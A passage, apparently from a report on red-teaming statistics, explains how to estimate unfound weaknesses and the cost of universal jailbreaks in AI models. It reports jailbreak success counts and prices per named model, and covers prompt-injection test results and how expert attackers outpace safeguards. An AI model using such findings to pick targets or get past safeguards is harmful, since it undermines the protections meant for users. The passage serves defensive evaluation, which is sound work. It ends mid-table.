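In the invented campaign, team B found eight of team A's 20 weaknesses, or 40%. If team B also found 40% of all the weaknesses, its 18 imply a total of

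20 × 18 / 8 = 45.

The teams found 30 weaknesses between them, so about 15 of the estimated 45 remain unfound. Their findings overlapped on only eight weaknesses, so the estimate could easily be wrong by chance alone. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to 43, plus or minus about 15.

This method doesn't require counting repeats within each team, but the teams have to work independently on the same version, without sharing notes until both have finished, and group their findings by the same rule. A manager who asks team B to avoid everything team A has found may get more new findings, but can't use the overlap to estimate how many remain.

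The methods behind the estimates of 42 and 45 both tend to give totals that are too low when some weaknesses are much harder to find than others, so the closeness of the two numbers does not confirm them. Suppose a system has ten weaknesses that every team finds and 50 that each team has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each team would find 20, with about 12 in common. Capture-recapture would then give a total of about 33, but the system has 60.

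### One set of findings, three groupings

The table shows how much the choice of grouping can change the estimates. The middle row uses the grouping described so far.

Suppose one of the 30 weaknesses was the English-only filter, and each team found it five times, with all ten findings in different languages. An analyst who groups the findings more finely, counting each language as a separate weakness, replaces one weakness found ten times with ten weaknesses found once each.

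For the coarser grouping, suppose each team found six of the 12 weaknesses seen once. An analyst who thinks each of team A's six shares an underlying flaw with one of team B's would merge the 12 into six pairs.

| Grouping | Weaknesses found | Seen once | Seen twice | Good–Turing | Chao1 | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser | 24 | 0 | 12 | 0% | 24 | 26 |
| Original | 30 | 12 | 6 | 1.2% | 42 | 45 |
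| Finer | 39 | 22 | 6 | 2.2% | 79 | 75 |

The same 90 findings could therefore suggest that the testers have found everything or only half. The grouping of rare findings matters most, because Good–Turing and Chao1 depend heavily on weaknesses seen once or twice. If an analyst split one of the six weaknesses seen twice into two, each seen once, Chao1 would rise from 42 to about 51. The developer should spend most of its checking time on these rare cases and settle the grouping before calculating any estimates, so that nobody can choose the grouping with the most comforting result.

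### How the assumptions fail

Red-teaming rarely meets the conditions that these estimators assume. The table shows whether the resulting estimates are usually too high or too low. The last two rows assume that the developer makes a fix partway through the round, after team A tests and before team B does, and wants an estimate for the fixed version.

| Problem | Good–Turing | Chao1 | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
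| Testers follow up their successes | Too low | Too low | Little direct effect |
| Both teams use the same public techniques | Too low for attackers with other techniques | Too low | Too low |
| Some weaknesses are much harder to find | Little effect | Too low | Usually too low |
| A mid-round fix removes weaknesses | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| A mid-round fix adds weaknesses | Too low | Too low | Little effect |

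A tester who gets a prohibited answer will naturally try the method again, perhaps with a small change. Suppose six of the unsuccessful probes had instead repeated earlier successes, so that six weaknesses seen once were seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%, and the Chao1 estimate from 42 to 31.5. The developer would then think that only one or two weaknesses remained unfound, although the system had not changed. Testers can reduce this error by labelling follow-up probes so that an analyst can leave them out.

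Two teams that read the same published jailbreaks will find many of the same weaknesses even if they never talk to each other, which makes the estimate too low. If they had each found as many weaknesses as before but only five in common, the estimate would have been 72 instead of 45. If team A specialises in biology and team B in hacking, they may find almost none of the same weaknesses, and the estimate will be far too high.

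A mid-round fix can have an even larger effect. Suppose that version 1 has 45 weaknesses and team A finds 20. The developer then makes a fix that removes ten of those 20 but adds ten new weaknesses, so version 2 also has 45. If team B finds 40% of them, it finds 18, but only four match team A's. The estimate is then 20 × 18 / 4 = 90, twice the true number for either version. All of this error comes from the removed weaknesses. If the fix had only added ten weaknesses, version 2 would have 55. Team B would find 22 of them, including eight of team A's, and the estimate would be 20 × 22 / 8 = 55, which is correct.

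Fixing weaknesses during a round makes Good–Turing and Chao1 overestimate how much is still unfound, because testers can't see a fixed weakness again. If the developer fixes a weakness an hour after testers first find it, it stays in the records as seen once, however common it was, and both estimates rise with the number of weaknesses seen once. New weaknesses that appear during the round lead to underestimates, because testers have had less time to find them.

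### Adaptive bias in software fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers also had to deal with testers that follow up successes, in their case programs. A blackbox fuzzer makes random changes to a fixed collection of starting inputs. A greybox fuzzer tracks which parts of the program being tested each input reaches. It adds any input that reaches new code to the collection and makes further changes to it, so it becomes more likely to reach nearby code as it runs. This changing likelihood causes an error in the estimates called *adaptive bias*.

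Böhme tested the ecological estimators on AFL, a greybox fuzzer, using six open-source programs and 8.2 months of total running time. Nobody knew the true number of paths, so the estimate at 100 hours served as the reference value. The average Chao1 estimate came within 10% of that value in the first 12 hours for four programs and took 48 hours for the other two. But the error was bound to shrink as each run approached 100 hours. For libxml2, the figures at 48 hours imply a total of about 9,900 paths, while AFL had found over 10,800 on average after 800 hours.

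Early estimates can also be too high. Twelve hours into a run on the image library libjpeg-turbo, AFL had found 4,944 paths, including 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, so the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. In another run on the same library, discoveries seemed to have levelled off at around 2,000 paths, then jumped to 2,500 after about 65 hours. Böhme explains that such jumps can occur when a fuzzer happens to produce a particular value that the program checks for, which lets it reach new code. A red team could see a similar jump if it discovers a new style of attack after weeks of few findings.

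Böhme expected adaptive bias to shrink as a campaign went on, and he thought the estimators performed well despite it. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The paper introduced two new classes of estimators to address this.

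Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that the standard estimators assume the chance of reaching each behaviour stays constant, but a greybox fuzzer changes that chance whenever it adds an input to its collection. Human testers also improve during a round, yet Good–Turing gives the thousandth probe the same weight as the hundredth.

A later correction tries to recover the conditions that the estimators need. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, predict how quickly a fuzzer will reach new code if it keeps running. Their method has four steps:

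1. Take a stretch of the campaign short enough that the fuzzer's behaviour didn't change much.
2. Shuffle the inputs in that stretch, so that early and late ones are mixed as if they came from a fuzzer that never adapted.
3. Estimate the rate of discovery at each point in the shuffled stretch, using the numbers of items seen once and twice.
4. Repeat this for many stretches, plot the estimates against the length of the campaign on logarithmic scales, and extend the line that fits them best.

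This reduced the prediction error at least tenfold on four of five programs, compared with a standard ecological method. Choosing a stretch involves a trade-off, because a longer one contains more data but also more adaptation.

An automated red team that sends millions of probes could try the same correction. The correction is unlikely to help with the 1,000 probes in the invented campaign, since a stretch of 100 would contain only about nine successes. It also can't predict a discovery that suddenly opens a new area of attack.

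Good–Turing can also overestimate the chance of finding something new when one test reveals many things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of more than 10. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one of these elements, which are three in this example, and so estimate 3%. On real programs, their method had a median error one-fifth as large as Good–Turing's.

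This correction is easy to apply to red-teaming. When each probe is a whole conversation, one successful conversation may expose several weaknesses. If the 12 weaknesses seen once came from only eight conversations, the chance that the next conversation reveals something new is about 0.8%, not 1.2%. The correction removes only the error from counting one conversation several times, so the true chance could still be well above 0.8% if the testers also followed up on their successes.

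### Uses on language models

Researchers seem to have published few applications of these estimators to language models, and the clearest recent examples are about what models know, not how to attack them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses Good–Turing to analyse errors about arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from general patterns. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related estimator to estimate how much a model knows but hasn't yet expressed in its answers. The experiments use samples of around 100,000, far more than most human red teams could produce.

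*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* is closer to red-teaming, although its models test ordinary code instead of being tested themselves. It compares 24 configurations and examines what share of the total vulnerabilities any one model finds. Overlap between the models' findings is the kind of data capture-recapture needs, but models trained on similar material may miss the same vulnerabilities, which would make the estimate too low.

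A developer with a large automated campaign could test the estimators on its own records. It would keep one version unchanged, use the estimators on the first half of the probes to predict how many new weaknesses the second half would find, and compare the prediction with the actual number. The same people should group the findings from both halves without knowing which half each came from. An accurate prediction would support using the estimators for similar automated attacks on that system, but human attackers might still find weaknesses that automated ones can't.

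## Reading the trend across rounds

The estimates so far used repeat findings from a single round, but the developer can also look at how the count of new weaknesses changes between rounds. In the invented campaign, it fell from 30 to 12 to 5. If the system had contained thousands of equally obvious weaknesses, the testers would have found nearly as many new ones in round 2 as in round 1. This steep fall suggests that they had already found much of what they were able to find.

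Software engineers have turned this reasoning into *reliability growth models*, formulas that use a program's failure record to predict how many flaws remain and how much more testing it needs.

### Formulas that expect fixes to remove flaws

In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a program starts with N flaws, and each one causes failures at the same rate, φ. After every failure, the programmers remove the flaw behind it and add no new ones. While they wait for failure number i, they have already removed i − 1 flaws, so failures arrive at the rate

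φ(N − i + 1).

Each fix lowers the rate by φ. With 50 flaws, the rate is 50φ before the first fix, 49φ after it, and φ when only one flaw is left.

The Goel–Okumoto model describes much the same process as a smooth curve. By time t, the expected number of flaws found is

a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the number that testers would find if they never stopped, and b is the rate at which they find each remaining flaw. The curve rises steeply at first and levels off at a.

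Under either formula, testers who put in the same effort each round find the same share of the remaining weaknesses. In the invented campaign, 12 is 40% of 30, and 5 is about 42% of 12. So about 40% of the remaining weaknesses escaped each round, and the testers had about a 60% chance of finding each one. If the 30 found in round 1 were 60% of the total, the total was 50. In the Goel–Okumoto formula, a is 50 and b is about 0.92 per round. The expected counts are then 30, 12 and 4.8, which leaves about three weaknesses after round 3, and the testers should find about two of them in round 4.

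Almost any steady decline over three rounds will fit a formula with two adjustable numbers, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks. A 50% chance and a total of 54 would give expected counts of 27, 13.5 and 6.75, and the real counts could easily differ from those by luck. About seven weaknesses would then remain instead of three.

The decline also isn't evidence that the fixes worked. The testers count only weaknesses they haven't found before, so the counts would have fallen in the same way if the developer had fixed nothing. If one fix in ten failed, about five of the 47 known weaknesses would still be open, more than the three unfound weaknesses estimated with the formula. The developer has to retest the known weaknesses to find the failed fixes.

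### Unequal flaws and imperfect fixes

Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, objected to the assumption that all flaws are equally easy to trigger. Testers find the easily triggered flaws first, so early fixes lower the failure rate a lot and later fixes lower it less and less. So a program may still contain many flaws after its failure rate has dropped sharply.

Fixes can also add flaws. The table gives three sets of assumptions that produce roughly the counts in the invented campaign. In the second row, version 1 has 43 easy weaknesses and 100 hard ones. In each round, the testers have a 65% chance of finding each easy weakness and a 2% chance of finding each hard one. In the third row, version 1 has 40 weaknesses, the testers have a 75% chance of finding each, and every fifth fix adds a new one.

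| Assumption | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Left after round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weaknesses, perfect fixes | 30 | 12 | 4.8 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| Easy and hard weaknesses | 30 | 11.7 | 5.3 | 96 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Equal weaknesses, imperfect fixes | 30 | 12 | 4.8 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.01 |

Nobody could tell from three counts whether 3 weaknesses remain or 96. A fourth count would hardly help, since the two predictions for it differ by only about one weakness. The testers could tell the difference only if they ran many more rounds and kept finding one or two new weaknesses in each.

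The third row matches the first because the testers are better at finding weaknesses, which makes up for the weaknesses that the fixes add. The developer would have to replay each new weakness on older versions to find out how many came from a fix.

A large number of hard-to-trigger flaws may not matter much for ordinary reliability, because users rarely run into them. But attackers look for them on purpose, so the 96 weaknesses in the second row could be a serious danger even though testers find only two or three in a round.

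### A new technique in round 4

Suppose a tester learns a new attack technique before round 4, and the team finds 14 new weaknesses instead of two. Luck can't explain the difference, because if the expected number were two, a count of 14 or more would occur less than once in a million rounds.

The estimate of 50 was based on the false assumption that the testers had the same chance of finding each remaining weakness in every round. They had no chance of finding these 14 with the old techniques, so the first three counts contained no information about them. The estimate covered only the weaknesses that the old techniques could reach, and it may still be a good estimate of those.

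Alternatively, the fixes made after round 3 may have created the 14 weaknesses. The developer can check by replaying the new attacks on version 1. If they work there, the weaknesses probably existed from the start.

Fitting the simple formula to all four counts would not fix the estimate. The best fit gives a total of about 78 weaknesses, with 17 or 18 still unfound, but its expected counts of 25, 17, 12 and 8 are far from the actual 30, 12, 5 and 14. It would be better to record which technique found each weakness and start a separate series for the new technique. That series has only one count so far, so nobody can yet say how fast it will fall.

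An analyst could also hide the problem by counting the 14 as one weakness, since a single technique found them all. The counts would then be 30, 12, 5 and 1, and the formula would seem to have worked well. This is another reason to set the grouping rule in advance.

### Whether fixing uses up the supply

Growth models assume that a program contains a limited supply of flaws, so each one removed leaves fewer for attackers to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the computer security researcher Eric Rescorla (2004) questioned whether this was true of security holes in practice. He argued that if fixing holes didn't noticeably reduce the supply, there was no reason to believe that disclosing them lowered the total cost of break-ins. He concluded that the available data couldn't rule out that people find holes in any given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods.

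Two years later, *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, reached a more hopeful conclusion about OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. Rescorla had studied four other systems and found a decline only in Red Hat 6.2, where other factors might have explained it. Ozment and Schechter thought his database was part of the problem because it didn't reliably record when each vulnerability had entered the code, so they dated each OpenBSD vulnerability themselves using the source code and its history.

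One study collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The decline was statistically significant but slow, since half of the 87 took at least 2.6 years to be reported.

Ozment and Schechter then tried seven growth models. Exponential models, the family that includes Goel–Okumoto, didn't fit. Only Musa's logarithmic model fit acceptably. In that model, each discovery lowers the rate by less than the one before, much as Littlewood's objection would suggest. In their fit, the rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024, so the last fix lowered it by less than half as much as the first. They estimated that people had found 67.6% of the older vulnerabilities, but that percentage needs caution because the standard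 logarithmic model has no finite total.

The decline looks much weaker once newer code is included. *Milk or Wine* counts the vulnerabilities reported or repaired during the life of each of 15 releases. In the original code, the average fell from 7.9 per release over the first seven releases to 4.0 over the last eight. In all code, it fell only from 10.4 to 8.4, because the developers kept adding code with its own vulnerabilities. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. They concluded that both became more secure, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

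At least 61% of OpenBSD's final code had stayed the same since the start of the study. Retraining an AI model between rounds may change its behaviour much more widely, so a developer who does this has less reason to expect a steady decline across rounds.

The choice of OpenBSD also limits the result. Ozment and Schechter reasoned that if even such a careful project showed no improvement, others probably wouldn't either. The improvement they did find doesn't tell us much about less careful projects.

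More seriously, vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking, for how long or with what skill. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they would need this information to measure how much harder OpenBSD's flaws had become to find. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to the Mozilla project changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A fall in fixes might therefore mean only that fewer people were working on them.

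The invented campaign has the same problem, although every round had 1,000 probes. If the testers were running out of ideas, their chance of finding each remaining weakness might have fallen from 50% in round 1 to 40% in round 2 and 28% in round 3. The counts would still have been 30, 12 and 5, but there would have been 60 weaknesses in total and 13 left after round 3.

In separate work, Ozment also criticised the assumption that flaws are discovered independently. Finding one flaw often shows people where to look for more, as the technique in round 4 did. On balance, the OpenBSD record is good evidence that sustained fixing can deplete the flaws in stable code. It gives much less support to a forecast made from three rounds on a system that keeps changing.

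### How long it takes to break a system

Another approach is to follow the effort needed for one serious success, since many safeguards aim only to make attacks slow and expensive.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the tests behind Davies's figures of ten minutes and seven hours. Expert red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak for each system that would get it to answer prohibited requests about biology. The newer system, released six months after the older one, took them roughly 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks were about equally effective, succeeding on 98% and 89% of requests, so the testers hadn't settled for a much weaker attack on the newer system.

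The ten minutes covered finding and applying a public attack, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. The comparison therefore leaves out the time someone else had spent inventing the public attack. If anyone had published the new jailbreak, the next person to attack the newer system might also have needed only minutes. A developer should record separately how long testers take with public methods and how long they take to invent new ones.

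Each search time also comes from a single search, and luck can greatly affect how long a search takes. If testers were equally likely to succeed in any minute of a search, these results would be compatible with a true increase of anywhere from almost nothing to about 1,600-fold. AISI doesn't name the systems, which may have come from different developers. Elsewhere it reports that two recent systems from different companies took 30 minutes and five hours to break, so some of the 40-fold difference could be due to differences between companies rather than progress over time.

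The UK AI Security Institute cautions that the time to jailbreak a model isn't a direct measure of danger, because a model that complies with a harmful request may give information that is inaccurate or that a novice can't use. It adds that a novice would probably take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. It also notes that progress was uneven, since one model took five hours to break on biological requests but only ten minutes on other harmful requests. Davies called the time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones.

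For automated attacks, a tester can measure computation instead of time. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) counted the arithmetic operations used by the target, any attacking model and the judge that scores the answers. They found how much computation an attack needed, on average, to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. This measure distinguishes a model that complies on the first try from one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth, although the attack success rate after ten tries is 100% for both.

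They applied this to successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. An attack that tries ready-made jailbreak templates took 52 trillion operations after the model had learned from example answers, 41 trillion after training on preferences between answers, and 26 trillion after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The last version was the least resistant to this attack, so a developer can't assume that later versions are safer. Computation isn't a pure measure of resistance, though, because a larger model uses more of it for every answer, whether or not its safeguards are better.

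### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expressed the effort in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques for FAR.AI, mostly by adapting public ones, and wrote software to combine them. In July 2026, they tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations and another 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

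To save money, the researchers first screened each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and attacks that passed again went on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of one by random search |
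|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The first two prices are the amount spent on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They exclude the cost of building the software, so Timm and colleagues present them as a measure of relative difficulty, not as what an attacker without these tools would pay.

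The price also depends heavily on what it covers. For cyber requests on Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, which is again an average over all the jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate that this costs $206 if the attacker screens candidates cheaply first, and $954 if the attacker tests every candidate in full. The highest of these prices is 40 times the lowest for the same model and the same kind of request, which is as large as AISI's difference between two systems. The four models ranked in the same order under all the settings Timm and colleagues tried, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single price.

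Running the same attacks on successive versions can also show where the safeguards have changed. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, so a single total across domains would have hidden the improvement in biology.

### Searches that end without a success

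When testers stop without finding a jailbreak, they know only that success would have taken longer than the time they spent. Statisticians call such a result *censored*. Leaving these searches out of the analysis makes a system look easier to break than it is, and the error grows as the system improves, because more searches fail.

Suppose five testers each have up to 20 hours to break a system. On version 1, they succeed after 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 hours, an average of five hours. On version 2, three succeed after 4, 8 and 12 hours, and the other two find nothing. The three successes average eight hours, which understates the improvement because it leaves out the two testers who failed. Counting each failure as 20 hours raises the average to 12.8, which is still too low because those testers would have needed more than 20 hours to succeed.

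If the chance of success is the same in every hour, a better estimate divides all the hours worked by the number of successes:

(4 + 8 + 12 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 21.3 hours.

By this estimate, version 2 takes more than four times as long to break as version 1. The median time, when the third of the five testers succeeded, rose from five hours on version 1 to 12 hours on version 2. Unlike the estimate, the median doesn't assume a constant chance of success.

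If all five had failed on version 2, they would have worked 100 hours without a success. The 3/n rule for clean retests also applies here, and gives a lower limit of about 33 hours (100 ÷ 3) on the average time to a success, with 95% confidence. The developer should report "above 33 hours" rather than "unbreakable".

Both calculations assume that testers' reasons for stopping are unrelated to how close they were to succeeding. A tester who gives up after three hours because nothing seems to be working would probably have needed much longer than average, so counting only those three hours makes the system look weaker than it is. The manager can avoid this by setting the time limit in advance and asking everyone to keep to it.

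FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is a limit of this kind. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. Strictly, the limit applies to the average cost of a random search, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about half of all attackers would succeed before spending $10,000.

There could also be many jailbreaks even if a search finds none. If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of possible combinations could still be universal. Since there are more than 100 million valid combinations, that could mean 300,000 working jailbreaks.

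Two censored results can't show which system is stronger. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two best models, also withstood every attack, so this test can't show whether the newer models are harder to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost as infinite when an attack doesn't reach its target within ten tries, which can be misleading. One attack on Tulu 3 has an infinite cost even though it succeeded on 42% of requests, and a few more tries might have taken it past 50%.

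Grader errors can also cause successful attacks to be recorded as censored results. In a sample of answers checked by people, FAR.AI's automated grader had missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology. If it missed that share for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the search did find biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. But finding none on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

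Finally, a limit applies only to the kind of search that produced it. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. AISI's testers, who could adapt their attacks and had grey-box access, often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. A few hours of a specialist's time costs far less than $14,200.

### Attackers who keep improving

The expert attacks show how much skill can affect these measurements. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Both searches used the same techniques, and the expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model. If testers improved this much between rounds, a developer could improve its safeguards tenfold and see no change in the cost of breaking them.

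Davies reports that attackers on his team have developed more sophisticated methods every time defenders have made progress. Suppose a team takes five hours to break version 1 and ten hours to break version 3. If practice has made the team twice as fast, version 3 is four times as hard to break. If the team has lost its best tester, version 3 may be no harder to break than version 1.

To estimate the change in the team's skill, the developer can keep a few old systems of similar difficulty that the team has never attacked, and give the team one each round. If the time needed to break them falls by half, the team has probably become about twice as fast. The old systems' weaknesses need to stay unpublished, or the team will seem to have improved more than it has.

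Software such as FAR.AI's can also hold attackers' skill constant, because it can run exactly the same attacks on every version. But the attack set is static, so a campaign also needs adaptive attackers. FAR.AI plans to revise its attacks as new methods appear. After each revision, it will need to run the old and new sets on the same models. Otherwise, a fall in price caused by better attacks could look like a decline in the safeguards.

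## Estimating the risk in use after the fixes

After round 3 of the invented campaign, the developer fixes the last five weaknesses found and releases version 4. To estimate how much harm to expect, the developer needs to know how often the system will fail in use. Even an exact count of the weaknesses still unfound wouldn't be enough, because one weakness might cause a failure every day and another might never cause any.

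The risk after the fixes depends on who is using the system. Ordinary users run into failures by accident, so their risk depends on how common each kind of request is, while the risk from attackers, who look for failures, depends on how much effort they make.

### Accidents and attacks

To find the risk in ordinary use, the developer multiplies the share of each kind of request by its chance of failure and adds up the results. Suppose that 99% of requests to version 4 are in common languages and fail 0.1% of the time, while the other 1% are in languages that the filter handles badly and fail 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is

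0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.3%.

Two-thirds of these failures come from the 1% of requests in languages the system handles badly. If those requests rose to 2% of the total, the overall failure rate would rise to 0.5% without any change to the system.

An attacker can send nothing but the rare kind of request, so its share of ordinary use is irrelevant. The number of attempts matters much more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

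1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99.99% in 10,000. A system whose failure rate seems negligible for ordinary users may therefore have little protection against an attacker who can script thousands of attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers who learn from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, while those who keep rewording an idea that the system reliably blocks will do worse.

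### Astra's success rate by attacker budget

In OpenAI's multi-turn test of GPT-6 Astra, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI plots the share of passes, which it calls the worst-case defender success rate, against n. If attempts were independent, a model that withstood 99.9% of single attempts would withstand 1,000 in a row only 37% of the time.

The curve is more informative than a single attack success rate because readers can look up the rate for the number of attempts a realistic attacker could make. But OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, so the curve describes only one layer of the target system. Attackers of the released product also face classifiers and may lose their accounts long before the thousandth attempt.

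Grader errors also matter more as the budget grows. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that at a high budget both the model and the grader have to be right every time. If a grader wrongly marked 0.1% of safe answers as unsafe, a model that never gave unsafe help would still have a 63% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. Testers should therefore check the answers behind any failures at the high end of the curve.

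Extending such a curve beyond the budgets tested is also risky. In the Gray Swan test of indirect prompt injections, the estimated chance of at least one success against Astra in 15 attempts was 8.5%, averaged over many harmful behaviours. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 0.6%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 99.7% of the time. If attacks instead always succeeded for 8.5% of the behaviours and never for the rest, the average would still be 8.5% after 1,000 attempts. A developer can distinguish these cases by reporting results for each behaviour at several budgets.

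### Correcting for how testers chose their probes

Red-teamers send a different mix of requests than users do. Suppose the testers of version 4 send half of their 1,000 probes in the common languages and half in the languages it handles badly. They will see about 100 failures, nearly all in the second group. That is a raw failure rate of 10%, while the true rate in ordinary use is 0.3%.

The developer can correct for this by giving each result a weight:

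weight = share of this kind of request in use / probability that the testers chose it.

A probe in a common language gets a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, and one in a badly handled language gets 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The developer adds up the weights of the failed probes and divides by the total number of probes. On average, there will be half a failure in the common languages and 100 in the others, so the estimate is

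(0.5 × 1.98 + 100 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.3%.

The testers can change the odds of choosing each kind of request after every result, to concentrate on whatever is failing, and the estimate will still be right on average. Suppose they choose a kind of request with probability q, it makes up a share s of ordinary use, and it fails with probability p. Each failure is weighted by s / q, so the average contribution of that kind of request to the estimate is q × (s / q) × p = s × p, which doesn't depend on q.

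The system version must stay the same throughout, or p will change. Every kind of request that matters must also have some chance of being chosen at each step. If the testers never tried the languages the system handles badly, no weighting could account for those failures.

The testers must also record the odds before each choice, which is difficult because people who follow a hunch can't say afterwards how likely they were to have it. Software can choose the kind of request at known odds and leave a person to write the probe, but then the weights correct only for how the kind was chosen. Within each kind, the person's probes may still be much harsher than real users' requests.

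Weighting can also make the estimate very noisy, though not in the example, where splitting the probes equally gives a variance about a third lower than copying ordinary use would. Suppose instead that the testers sent only 1% of their probes in the common languages. A single failure there would have a weight of 99 and raise the estimate by almost ten percentage points. In about 99 rounds out of 100, the testers would see no such failure and estimate 0.2%. In the remaining round, they would estimate about 10%. These estimates average 0.3%, but no single one is reliable.

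A simple precaution is to draw a tenth of the probes at random from ordinary use and let the testers choose the rest. If the developer calculates each probe's weight from its combined probability of being selected by either method, no weight can exceed 10.

Weighting can't estimate the risk from attackers in the same way, because attackers will switch to whatever works and so have no fixed mix of requests to use in the calculation.

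### Looking at results before the end

A team that sends probes for several weeks will want to check the results as they come in, but ordinary confidence limits don't account for repeated checks. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and a team wants to show that it is lower. The team will stop and declare success if it sees no failures in the first 299 probes, at most one in the first 473, or at most two in the first 628. Each check has just under a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one passes is about 9%. If the team kept adding such checks, it would eventually pass one.

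A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It gives a range for the failure rate after every probe, and with 95% probability all of those ranges contain the true rate. The team can check the results as often as it likes and stop for any reason.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who doubts that the failure rate is as high as 1%. The gambler starts with $1 and bets half their money on each probe being clean, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. A clean probe adds about 0.5% to the gambler's money, and a failure halves it. If the rate is 1% or more, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore rule out a rate of 1% or more, with 95% confidence, as soon as the gambler has $20.

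This takes 595 probes if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 138. The 3/n rule needs only about 300 probes without a failure, but it includes no way to continue after one. The confidence sequence comes from repeating the bet in both directions for every possible failure rate and keeping the rates that the bets haven't yet ruled out.

The same approach works for weighted results if the weights have a known maximum. It doesn't work across a fix, because the ranges are all for the failure rate of a single version. After a fix, the team has to start again or justify counting the earlier results.

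### What the old version's record is worth

Suppose version 3 handled 1,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, and the developer then fixed five weaknesses to make version 4. Treating all 1,000 results as if they came from version 4 would ignore the possibility that a fix broke something. But discarding them would lose useful evidence if most of the system is the same.

Safety engineers have the same problem. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use as evidence only if the system and the conditions are identical. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) suggests that this may be too strict, since small changes rarely reduce reliability radically, though they can. Self-driving cars change continually, and *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini,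 2022) describes repeating substantial road testing for every new version as unaffordable.

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities with the test results. Few developers could justify starting probabilities in that much detail. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable starting probabilities that fit those beliefs.

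Suppose the developer wants to know how confident it can be that version 4 fails on no more than 1% of ordinary requests. Before testing, it was 80% confident that version 3 failed on no more than 1 in 10,000. It is also 95% confident that the fixes made the failure rate no worse. The least favourable starting probabilities consistent with these two beliefs are:

| Possibility | Probability before testing | Chance of 1,000 clean results on version 3 |
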